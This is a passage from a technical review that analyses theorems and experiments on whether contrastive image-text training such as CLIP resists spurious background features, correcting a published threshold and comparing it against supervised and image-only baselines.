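- $-(A-\alpha^2)$ for the partner class
- at most $\beta(A+\alpha^2)$ for a class from another pair

The last score occurs when the other pair's two faint features agree in sign, and with hundreds of pairs that is practically certain to happen somewhere in the image. The correct class wins if $A-\alpha^2 > \beta(A+\alpha^2)$, which rearranges to

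$$1+(m-1)\beta^2 > \alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Xue and colleagues prove that zero-shot accuracy in the shifted test is 100% under this condition. A green tree's score with its own class is $A+\alpha^2$, which is the highest score whether or not the condition holds, so accuracy on unshifted data is always 100%. Unlike in the Gaussian model, robustness here does not lower ordinary accuracy.

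### The supervised classifier

For a linear classifier trained on labels with the cross-entropy loss, Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy in the shifted test is at most

$$50\% + \frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2-8}$$

With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, the denominator is $101\cdot\frac49-8 = 36.9$, and the bound is 55.4%. The paper rounds this up to 60%.

The true supervised accuracy is lower, at exactly 50%. As before, gradient descent converges to the direction of the shortest weights that separate the training classes by a fixed margin. The proof constructs a candidate for these weights and shows that it is close to the real solution, but a symmetry argument shows that it is exactly right. Reversing both features of any other pair, and swapping that pair's two class labels, leaves the training set unchanged. Because the shortest solution is unique, the "tree" weights must also stay unchanged,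 so they must be zero on every other pair's features. The shortest combination of the two remaining weights that reaches the margin is proportional to $(1, \alpha)$. A bare tree then gets a score proportional to $1-\alpha^2$, which is negative whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, so the partner class scores higher.

The supervised learner also trains on wolf photographs that contain bare trees. Because these are labeled "wolf", training requires only that the "tree" weights not score them too highly. Bare trees already score low on those weights, so they don't affect the solution. Xue and colleagues explain in a poster that a caption can identify the bare trees as trees, which no label does.

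The supervised weights are $(1, \alpha)$ and the contrastive weights are $(A, \alpha)$, so the contrastive classifier's advantage comes entirely from the factor $A$. The supervised classifier reaches 100% accuracy only when $\alpha^2$ is below $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, while the contrastive classifier reaches it when $\alpha^2$ is below $A$ times that bound.

### How many classes the guarantee needs

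In the paper's example, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, the fraction $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ is 2, and the condition for the contrastive model becomes

$$1+\frac{m-1}{9} > 200, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m > 1{,}792$$

The guarantee therefore applies only if there are at least 1,793 pairs, or 3,586 classes, even when captions report everything. Xue and colleagues use these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to illustrate the supervised theorem but do not work out what the values imply for the contrastive one.

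At 1,793 pairs, a bare tree scores 100.11 with its own class and 100.04 with the strongest rival. At 1,791 pairs, the rival scores higher by about the same margin. Every bare tree in the model has the same score, so nearly all of them become correctly classified at the same point, and accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. With noise, or with features that vary continuously, accuracy would rise gradually, and the method would not start to work at an exact number of classes.

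The representation also needs at least 3,586 dimensions. The singular values that belong mainly to greenness are about 100 times as large as those mainly for the trees, because the spurious features are ten times as strong. An encoder with only 1,793 dimensions would keep the greenness directions and drop the tree directions, and accuracy would return to 50%.

With 1,000 classes, so $m=500$, the two published guarantees are furthest apart at $\beta\approx0.36$ and $\alpha\approx5.5$, where contrastive accuracy is 100% and the supervised bound is 89.5%. The contrastive condition limits $\alpha$ for each $\beta$, and the supervised bound is tightest just under that limit. With fewer than about 900 classes, the supervised bound is never below 100% where the contrastive guarantee holds, so the two theorems together imply no advantage for the contrastive model.

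This reflects the supervised bound more than the method. With the exact supervised figure of 50%, the gap at 1,000 classes is 50 points for any $\alpha$ between 1 and the contrastive ceiling. That ceiling is 5.3 when $\beta=1/3$, and no value of $\beta$ raises it above 6.7, so with 1,000 classes a spurious feature ten times as strong as the core feature always exceeds the ceiling.

### The caption threshold

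Xue and colleagues then let captions leave things out. A caption always gives the core feature of its own class, and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. In the "tree" column, $A$ becomes $1+\pi(m-1)\beta^2$ and the weight on greenness stays at $\alpha$. Accuracy in the shifted test is 100% if $\pi$ is above

$$\tilde\pi = \frac{1}{(m-1)\beta^2}\left(\alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}-1\right)$$

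and at most 50% if it is below. (The second half is true up to a term of order $2^{-m}$, for the rare images in which no other pair's features agree in sign.) With 10,000 classes, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, the threshold is 35.8%.

At $\pi=0$ the captions are just labels, and the contrastive weights are $(1, \alpha)$, the same as the supervised ones. In this model, then, the gain comes entirely from what the captions mention, not from the loss itself. In the Gaussian model, label-only captions still gave the contrastive model at least 17 points over the supervised bound.

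For the off-diagonal entry to cancel, the captions need only the word "tree" and don't have to mention that a tree is bare. This helps because people seldom mention what is missing from a picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contain a negation that describes the image.

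### How much a caption would have to mention

The condition depends on the number of classes only through $d = \pi(m-1)$, the average number of other classes' core features that a caption mentions. In terms of $d$, $A = 1+d\beta^2$. The same formula holds if each image contains a few other features instead of a trace of every one. In the theorem, having many classes helps only because every image then contains more features for the caption to mention.

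The table gives the smallest whole number $d$ that satisfies the condition.

| Strength of the spurious feature | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1/3$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | 23 | 10 | 9 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 389 | 64 | 45 |
| $\alpha=5$ | 2,956 | 442 | 297 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 12,123 | 1,792 | 1,197 |

Real captions have a much smaller $d$ than the entries in the table. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared captions with exhaustive annotations for 500 photographs. The average photograph contained 8.04 annotated objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. If one of the 2.7 is the class itself, $d$ is about 1.7. Even a caption that listed every object would have a $d$ of about 7, less than any entry in the table. With $d=1.7$ and $\beta=1/3$, the largest tolerable $\alpha$ rises only from 0.71 for the supervised classifier to 0.77.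 The comparison is rough because objects in a photograph are not quite the same as the model's features, but real captions fall short by at least a factor of five.

Captions vary in how much they leave out. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) compared captions with object labels for 73 kinds of object in the COCO dataset. Even the object with the highest reporting bias was mentioned about half as often as it appeared, so a $\pi$ of 0.5 or more may be realistic for some objects. But even a $\pi$ of 1 would not help much when a photograph contains only eight objects. Collecting more captions does not change $d$ if people keep writing them in the same way. Kamath and colleagues attribute such omissions to the ordinary convention of leaving out what the reader has no reason to need. They studied spatial relations, counts, negation and time, but the same reasoning would apply to a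 tree in the background of a wolf photograph.

### The penalty again

These large numbers come from the linearised loss, not from a lack of information in the captions. When captions report everything, the tree value in the caption exactly equals the tree value in the image. A least-squares fit that predicts the caption's tree value from the image features would therefore put all its weight on the tree and none on greenness, whatever $\alpha$ is and with as few as two pairs of classes. The least-squares version of the loss in *TRACER*, by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, would find this solution, as would a supervised model trained to predict every object in the caption instead of a single label.

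Incomplete captions bring back some weight on greenness, but the requirement is much milder. If each image contains features from seven other pairs and $\beta=1/3$, the least-squares version reaches 100% once captions mention about 26% of the other features, again regardless of $\alpha$. With $\beta=0.2$, it needs 18%. The survey's captions mentioned about 1.7 of 7 other objects, or 24%, which is slightly below the first threshold and above the second. When captions are only labels, this version also stays at about 50%.

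Whether ordinary captions mention enough depends heavily on how the loss treats correlated features, and the linearised loss is the less favourable version. Under both versions, captions from other classes can show which of two features a word refers to. But if every image with "tree" in its caption also shows green leaves, neither version can separate trees from green leaves.

### Evidence from trained models

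None of the experiments in the paper isolates inter-class sharing. The coloured digits have only two classes, so there are no others to learn from. On photographs from COCO and Conceptual Captions, Xue and colleagues found that replacing captions with labels made CLIP-style training less robust. Labels omit mentions of other objects, but they also omit descriptions of how members of a class differ, so either mechanism could explain the result. A direct test would delete the word "tree" only from captions of other classes and then measure accuracy on bare trees.

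In the closest experiment, from *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on captioned photographs plus images in other styles, such as clip art and paintings. They then tested the models on sketches of classes never seen as sketches in training. Without any sketches in training, accuracy was 30.1%. Adding sketches of other classes lowered it to 28.1%. When the added sketches instead showed classes that were not among the possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Including sketches of the tested classes themselves gave 44.3%.

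Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. The cross-covariance matrix would produce the same error if training sketches came only with captions about certain classes. Sketch style would get a positive weight in those classes' columns, which would bias the classification of any other sketch towards those classes. The data model of Xue and colleagues rules out this problem by giving each pair of classes its own spurious feature.

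The rise to 36.9% is evidence that training on some classes can improve robustness for others, though not quite by the mechanism in the theorem. The tested objects did not appear in the added sketches, even in the background, or in their captions, so in the linear model these image-caption pairs would add nothing to the objects' core weights. Kempf and colleagues found that models which generalised better shared more features between styles, and a linear encoder with a fixed direction for each feature cannot learn to share them. The replacement sketches also came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so part of the difference between 28.1% and 36.9% may be due to the images themselves.

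## When the background signal is strong

In the Gaussian model of Xue and colleagues, the grass and the cow are equally strong features, although in many photographs the grass fills more of the picture. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, keep the linearised loss and the two Gaussian features but make the background stronger. They prove that zero-shot classification then gets at least about half of the minority examples wrong. The two theorems apply to the same model at different background strengths. Wang and colleagues also collected animal photographs on which CLIP lost more accuracy than ImageNet classifiers did, although that comparison depends heavily on how they chose the photographs.

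### The same model with a stronger ground

Let $\mu$ be the average strength of the ground feature when the animal's is 1. The two features are then

$$z_{\text{animal}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_c^2), \qquad z_{\text{ground}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu a, \sigma_s^2)$$

As before, the ground type $a$ equals the label $y$ with probability $q$ in training, and the captions report both features in full. The cross-covariance matrix is

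$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma_c^2 & \mu(2q-1) \\ \mu(2q-1) & \mu^2+\sigma_s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The prompt for "cow" selects the first column. A cow on sand has an average animal value of 1 and an average ground value of $-\mu$, so its average score is

$$1+\sigma_c^2-\mu^2(2q-1)$$

When this is negative, the classifier misclassifies more than half of the minority examples. With $\sigma_c = 1$ and $q$ close to 1, that happens when $\mu$ is above $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. A weaker correlation raises the threshold, to 1.83 if the ground matches the animal in only 80% of the training photographs.

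The table gives accuracies for $\sigma_c = 1$, $q$ close to 1 and $\sigma_s$ close to 0. The third column is for captions that name the class and the ground but never describe the individual animal.

| Strength of the ground, $\mu$ | Minority examples, full captions | Minority examples, captions without the animal's variation | Unshifted data, full captions | Shifted test, full captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
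| 1 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 81.2% |
| 1.41 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| 1.5 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 57.9% |

The row for $\mu = 1$ shows the positive result of Xue and colleagues, and the rows for 1.5 and 2 are in the region that Wang and colleagues study. The rows differ only in $\mu$. Rich captions help in both regions, but at $\mu = 1.5$ they raise minority accuracy from 11% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. If captions describe the animal's variation with probability $\pi$, the threshold is $\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_c^2}$ for $q$ close to 1. When $\sigma_c = 1$, the richest captions therefore raise it only from 1 to 1.41.

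### The published threshold

Wang and colleagues give the threshold as $(\sigma_c^2+2)/2$, which is 1.5 at $\sigma_c = 1$. Their cross-covariance matrix has $2\mu q-1$ where the calculation above has $\mu(2q-1)$, and their score for a minority example uses a ground value of $-1$ instead of $-\mu$. Both pairs of expressions agree at $\mu = 1$ and differ when $\mu > 1$. The published formula gives a minority accuracy of 50% at $\mu = 1.5$ and 31% at $\mu = 2$, compared with 45% and 16% in the table.

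The theorem's conclusion still holds after the correction. When $q$ is close to 1, the corrected average score is lower than the published one by $(\mu-1)^2$, so the classifier fails for every $\mu$ the theorem predicts and also for $\mu$ between 1.41 and 1.5.

### Why the strength of a feature matters

Under the linearised loss, doubling the strength of the ground quadruples its contribution to the score. The ground's covariance with the word "cow" doubles, which doubles the classifier's weight on the ground. That weight then multiplies the ground value in the new image, which has also doubled.

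Unlike the linearised loss, least squares gives the same predictions whatever the scale of its features. If someone records a feature in centimetres instead of metres, its values become a hundred times larger, the fitted weight becomes a hundred times smaller, and the predictions stay the same. Under the linearised loss, the weights don't cancel a change of scale in this way, because the penalty treats a unit of weight the same on every feature.

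If a linear encoder works directly on pixels, and the animal and the ground have the same contrast in each pixel, the strength of each feature is proportional to the square root of the number of pixels it covers. $\mu^2$ is then the ratio of the two areas, and at $\sigma_c = 1$ the classifier starts to fail when the ground covers twice as much of the picture as the animal. This fits how Wang and colleagues describe their condition, in which the spurious features take up a relatively large part of the image. A trained network does not weigh features by area so directly, so the factor of two is only an illustration.

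The choice of penalty affects the negative theorem as much as the positive one. A model trained with the least-squares version of the loss in *TRACER*, by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, can rescale its weights, so its minority accuracy is the same at any $\mu$ as at $\mu = 1$. The outcome then depends on the content of the captions and not on the strength of the background.

### Failure compared with supervised learning

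A contrastive classifier that gets most minority examples wrong may still be more robust than a supervised one. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover supervised learning, so it cannot show which is more robust.

With $\sigma_c = 1$ and one minority example in every 2,001 training examples, as in the earlier calculation, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution gets 0.3% of minority examples right. This holds however strong the background signal $\mu$ is, because the classifier can rescale its weights. The contrastive classifier's minority accuracy falls below one third, the upper bound that Sagawa and colleagues proved for the supervised classifier at $\mu = 1$, when $\mu$ is about 1.7. It falls to 0.3% only when $\mu$ reaches about 2.8. Between these two values of $\mu$, the contrastive classifier fails but probably still does better than the supervised one.

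Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the CLIP objective cannot offer additional robustness. Only their experiments can support that broader conclusion.

### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on ColoredCOCO, which shows nine kinds of object from the COCO dataset on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had that class's own background colour, and the rest had colours drawn from ten others. In the shifted test, each object appeared on other classes' colours.

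They compared three ways of fine-tuning. Two used CLIP's contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that also named the background colour. The third added a new classifier to the image encoder and trained the whole network on labels. The table gives the accuracies for two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Training | ResNet-50, unshifted | ResNet-50, shifted | ViT-B/16, unshifted | ViT-B/16, shifted |
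|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Contrastive, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing among nine classes would give 11% accuracy, and all but one of the fine-tuned models scored below that under shift. The models had learned something about the objects, since colour alone could not account for 94% accuracy on the unshifted data, but a misleading colour usually outweighed what they had learned. The contrastive loss did not prevent this drop in accuracy. The only substantial difference between the objectives is the 21% accuracy of one contrastive model, and no similar difference appears with the ResNet-50.

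The experiment does not test Xue and colleagues' claim that rich captions improve robustness. "A photo of a dog in green background" contains more information than "a photo of a dog", but only about the background. Neither caption describes how this dog differs from other dogs, so $\pi$ is zero for both. In the linear model, contrastive training on such captions gives at most 50% accuracy on minority examples when the background signal is at least as strong as the animal signal and the correlation is close to perfect.

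Two details of the procedure also favoured reliance on colour. Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on unshifted data, where the colour helps. The models had also already learned to recognise the objects, so learning nine colours may well have been the quickest way to improve on 70%.

### Coloured digits with perfect captions

A weak text encoder could explain the collapse on ColoredCOCO. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues built MultiColoredMNIST from handwritten digits with added colour and replaced the text encoder with a perfect code, with one entry for each digit and one for each colour.

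The experiments varied the number of classes from 2 to 10 and how reliably the digit and the colour each indicated the label. Across the 24 settings, when colours were assigned at random in the test, the contrastive model's accuracy on the two digits whose colours correlated with the label was between 1.2 points below and 3.5 points above the supervised model's. When the test reversed the usual colours, it was between 4.1 points below and 2.7 points above. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

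The reliability of the two features mattered far more than the objective. The table shows the two-class results with reversed colours.

| Digit matches the label | Colour matches the label | Contrastive | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 75% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| 75% | 90% | 16.4% | 17.1% |

However, the two training methods were very similar by construction. Wang and colleagues used a perfect code for the captions and replaced the contrastive loss with two ordinary classification losses, one for the digit and one for the colour. The "contrastive" model is therefore a supervised classifier with an extra output for the colour. It is never trained to match an image to its own caption over the others in the batch, which is what distinguishes the contrastive loss.

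The perfect captions again leave out variation within a class, such as the slant or thickness of a digit, so the result is compatible with Xue and colleagues' coloured-digit experiment. In that experiment, the contrastive model did better when most captions named the exact digit within a class.

### CounterAnimal

Experiments with artificial colours do not show whether ordinary backgrounds mislead CLIP. To find out, Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test set of photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They collected 300–800 recent photographs of each kind of animal, removed those that were unclear or in which the animal did not fill most of the picture, and labelled the backgrounds by hand.

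They then ran a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on the photographs. It is a vision transformer that divides images into coarser patches than ViT-B/16, and it was trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. When its accuracy on an animal differed by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. This gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

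Across all 45 animals, the accuracy of the model used for the selection fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Other CLIP models had smaller but still substantial drops. ImageNet classifiers mostly dropped less than CLIP models of the same architecture, which seems to contradict CLIP's reputation for robustness.

Wang and colleaguesselected the hard photographs using the errors of one of the models they tested, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points, for OpenAI's CLIP models and for ImageNet classifiers.

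| Architecture | CounterAnimal, CLIP | CounterAnimal, ImageNet | CounterAnimal-I, CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

The comparison reverses, with each family of models doing worse on the backgrounds that gave one of its members trouble. Wang and colleagues expected this because web images and ImageNet contain different spurious correlations, and they argue that a fair test of CLIP needs photographs chosen for CLIP. That difference is a good reason not to rely only on test sets designed around ImageNet models. But neither CounterAnimal nor CounterAnimal-I can show whether CLIP is more or less robust in general.

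Raw drops also exaggerate the difference because the ImageNet classifiers are more accurate on the easy photographs. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 73.1% on the easy photographs and 56.6% on the hard ones, while VGG-11, an older ImageNet classifier, scored 73.4% and 56.1%. In other pairs with nearly equal accuracy on the easy photographs, CLIP scored between 7 points lower and 2 points higher on the hard ones. In similar pairs on CounterAnimal-I, excluding the ResNet-50 used for the selection, CLIP was about 2 to 10 points ahead. Together, the results from the two collections slightly favour CLIP, although the selection may not have been equally severe in both.

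*From What to How* (2025) tested how well models distinguish real members of an ImageNet class from images that contain only a misleading cue for it. CLIP handled the misleading cues better than linear classifiers, but was much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with writing in the image. Some of the cues were already known artefacts of particular datasets, which may have favoured CLIP in the same way that CounterAnimal-I did.

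The drops also vary widely among models that share the contrastive objective. For the large ViT-L/14 architecture, the drop on CounterAnimal was 17.6 points after training on LAION-400M, 16.0 on the larger LAION-2B and 9.4 on the more carefully filtered DataComp-1B. These differences suggest that the training data matters, but CLIP and ImageNet models differ in both data and objective. Separating the two effects requires training with each objective on the same images.

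### How much of the drop comes from the background

The hard photographs differ from the easy ones in more than background. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, another web collection, for each animal and counted how often each background appeared in the 100 closest matches. The hard background was rarer for most animals, as a spurious correlation would require. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once.

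Arctic foxes, however, appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times, yet the selecting model's accuracy on them fell from 67% on snow to 26% on grass. Ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, appeared on snow 13 times and on grass 15 times, and accuracy fell from 96% to 67%. Both animals are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so the photographs on grass probably differ in the animal's appearance as well as the background. A model that ignored the background could therefore still be less accurate on them.

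In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the backgrounds from both groups by cutting out each object with a segmentation model, placing it on grey, then cropping and enlarging the picture. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have disappeared if the backgrounds caused the whole drop.

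That version chose the cut-out to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label, which requires knowing the label. A version that chose without the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. Removing the background therefore closed about two fifths of the original gap, and this may overstate the background's role, because cropping also makes small animals larger. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

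*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reaches a much lower estimate with a different method. It hides one region of each image at a time from the encoder and measures how much the similarity with the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie in the background. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. The most common errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

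The method Agarwal and colleagues use probably misses some effects of the background. Snow may supply evidence for "polar bear" that helps CLIP choose that label over a similar animal's. On grass, that evidence is gone, and CLIP may choose the wrong label even when the image's similarity to that label depends entirely on the bear. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as an error about the object, although the change in background caused it.

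The paper's own test set, COVAR, gives some support for this reading. It was built from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes, with an image-editing model placing every object in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, yet the method classed only 15.6% of the errors as background-driven, or about 7.5% of the images. Editing may have damaged the objects and caused some of the drop, but the large gap between 23.8 points and 7.5% suggests that the method undercounts background-driven errors. The masking experiment is therefore the better guide for CounterAnimal, and it indicates that backgrounds are a substantial cause but probably not the main one.

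### Smaller objects and colour words

COVAR also allows a rough test of whether the relative strength of the background matters in trained models. Agarwal and colleagues made more versions of each edited image, including some with a smaller object and some from another viewpoint. In the linear model, halving an animal's height and width halves its feature value. With weights of $(2, 1)$, the average score of a cow on sand then falls from 1 to 0, and the extra ground that becomes visible lowers it further.

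For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the changes of scale reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the background-driven share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changes of viewpoint reduced accuracy by almost as much, to 26.1%, but the share rose only to 16.8%. The share was also higher with changes of scale in all 17 other CLIP variants tested. This pattern fits the role of $\mu$ in the theorem better than a general loss of accuracy would. The experiments included no classifiers trained only on ImageNet labels, so they do not show whether contrastive training makes the problem worse.

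Recent evidence on colour concerns the prompts more than the image encoder. Some zero-shot classifiers add descriptions written by a language model to each class name, such as "red" for a strawberry. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* that this description is wrong for every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of line drawings without colour. In the linear model, such a prompt resembles a "cow" prompt that contains some grass, and the grass does more damage when the background signal is strong. At $\mu = 1.5$, using the training average, $(1, 1.5)$, as the prompt would reduce minority accuracy from 45% to 24%.

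The measured effect was much milder. With a CLIP ResNet-50, adding the written descriptions to the class names raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 31.6% to 33.8%, so the benefit of the longer prompts outweighed any harm from the misleading words. On ImageNet-R, which contains art and cartoon versions of ImageNet classes, accuracy fell slightly, from 58.1% to 57.3%. Gare and colleagues did not test colour words separately from other descriptions, so the size of the colour words' effect is unknown.

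## Comparing image-text with image-only contrastive learning

The theorems so far compare image-text contrastive learning with supervised learning, which uses a different loss and no text. Image-only contrastive learning, such as SimCLR, uses the same kind of loss as image-text learning but without the text. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring, and trains one encoder to match the two copies to each other rather than to copies of other images. Image-text learning does better in the main theorem comparing the two contrastive methods, but that theorem concerns random noise rather than spurious features.

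### Signal and noise

Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, model an image $x$ and its caption $t$ as vectors with two halves:

$$x = [\,y\mu,\ \xi\,], \qquad t = [\,y\tilde\mu,\ \tilde\xi\,]$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The vectors $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ are fixed signals that carry the label, and $\xi$ and $\tilde\xi$ are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The caption's noise is independent of the image's. In image-only training, the altered copy has the same signal as the original image, and its noise is $\xi$ plus a little fresh noise, so the image and its copy share almost all of their noise.

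Each encoder is a single layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. A neuron applies the same weights to both halves of the input and adds the two results. Gradient descent trains the encoders with a softmax loss.

The theorems depend on the ratio of the signal's length to the typical length of the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d}$$

Huang and colleagues assume that, for $n$ training examples, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ stays of constant order, $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, and the caption's signal is at least 2.66 times as strong as the image's. Under these assumptions, both methods reach a training loss close to zero. The image-only encoder's test error stays above a positive constant, while the image-text encoder's tends to zero.

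The test images contain a different signal, $\nu$, which overlaps only slightly with $\mu$. The published condition sets an upper limit on the overlap but no lower one. It allows $\nu = 0$, in which case the test images contain no information about the class, so the positive theorem must also require a minimum overlap.

The test fits a linear classifier to the encoder's output using labelled examples from the shifted distribution, so it is not zero-shot. With enough of these examples, a linear classifier on the raw input would make no errors, because one half of the input contains the signal without noise. The image-only encoder does worse than no encoder because each of its neurons sums its responses to the signal and the noise.

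### Why the stronger caption signal matters

The proof compares how fast the network learns the signal with how fast it memorises the noise in individual training images. Let $u$ be an image neuron's response to the signal $\mu$, and $v$ the matching text neuron's response to $\tilde\mu$. Early in image-only training, a step of gradient descent changes $u$ by approximately

$$u \leftarrow u + \kappa\|\mu\|^2\,u$$

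where $\kappa$ is a small constant that includes the learning rate. In image-text training, each encoder learns from the other's response:

$$u \leftarrow u + \kappa\|\mu\|^2\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \kappa\|\tilde\mu\|^2\,u$$

If the caption's signal is $c$ times as strong as the image's, both responses soon grow at the rate $\kappa\|\mu\|\|\tilde\mu\| = c\,\kappa\|\mu\|^2$, which is $c$ times the image-only rate. The response to one training image's noise grows at a rate of about $2\kappa\sigma^2 d/n$ under either method. Dividing the two rates gives

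$$\frac{\text{signal rate}}{\text{noise rate}} \approx \tfrac12\, n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 \ \text{(image-only)}, \qquad \tfrac{c}{2}\, n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 \ \text{(image-text)}$$

In the simulation of Huang and colleagues, $n = 100$, $d = 2{,}000$, $\|\mu\| = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 3$. The ratio is 0.6 for image-only training and 1.9 for image-text training, so the image-only encoder should learn mostly noise and the image-text encoder mostly signal. Measured test accuracy was about 50% for image-only training and nearly 100% for image-text training. With 200 training images instead of 100, the image-only ratio would be 1.25, and by this rough calculation the image-only encoder would learn the signal too.

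The advantage in this theorem comes from $c$, the strength of the caption's signal. If $c$ were 1, the two ratios would be equal. Another photograph that showed the animal more clearly would give the same advantage in place of the caption, and so might a copy of the image with much of its noise removed.

The independence of noise between images and captions matters more when training examples far outnumber input dimensions. Independent noise then averages out of the cross-covariance between images and captions, but noise shared by two copies of an image remains in the cross-covariance between those copies. In an earlier analysis with linear encoders, Nakada and colleagues also showed that image-text training can learn features better than contrastive training on each modality separately.

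CLIP's training is far from the conditions of the theorem by Huang and colleagues. With 400 million pairs, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1$ would require a signal 1/20,000 the length of the noise. $n^2$ is $1.6\times10^{17}$, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values.

### Noise is not a spurious feature

The noise $\xi$ in this model is independent of the class, so memorising it does not help a network on new images, even those from the training distribution. Grass behind a cow does predict the class in that distribution, so a classifier that relies on it does well on new images drawn from it. The theorem therefore explains how captions could prevent overfitting, but not how they could prevent reliance on a background that predicts the label.

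The loss also leaves out intra-class contrasting, a mechanism Xue and colleagues rely on. For both methods, Huang and colleagues contrast each example only with examples of the other class. This requires class labels, which CLIP's training does not use. When Xue and colleagues removed same-class pairs from CLIP's loss in an experiment on COCO, robustness fell.

Excluding same-class comparisons may matter less when there are many classes. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes how the ordinary contrastive loss approaches the version without these comparisons as the number of classes grows, and proves that the two versions learn similar representations under certain conditions. With 1,000 equally common classes, about one comparison in 1,000 is within a class, whereas it would be one in two in the two-class model of Huang and colleagues.

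Their experiment on coloured digits does include a spurious feature. In training, certain colours went with certain digits 77.5% of the time, and the test reversed the pairing. The image-text model scored 82.13% on the test and a SimCLR model scored 12.68%, although their training accuracies were almost equal, at 87.77% and 88.43%.

However, the captions used the same perfect code as Wang and colleagues' captions, so the image-text model in effect had digit labels while learning its representation, and the SimCLR model did not. That difference could explain most of the 69-point gap.

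### Supervised contrastive learning and a mistaken limit

In an appendix, Xue and colleagues compare contrastive methods on data that contain a spurious feature. They start with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which uses images and labels but no text. SupCon pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes. Xue and colleagues analyse a linear version with a quadratic penalty, similar to the linearised loss.

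In the Gaussian model of cows and camels, the minimiser depends only on the two class averages, $(1, 2q-1)$ and its negative. The encoder therefore reduces each image to one number:

$$z_{\text{animal}} + (2q-1)\,z_{\text{ground}}$$

Theorem F.1 states that any linear classifier on this representation has an accuracy of at most about 50% in the shifted test, and that its accuracy on minority examples approaches zero. The proof does not support either figure. With the natural choice of sign, accuracy on minority examples is

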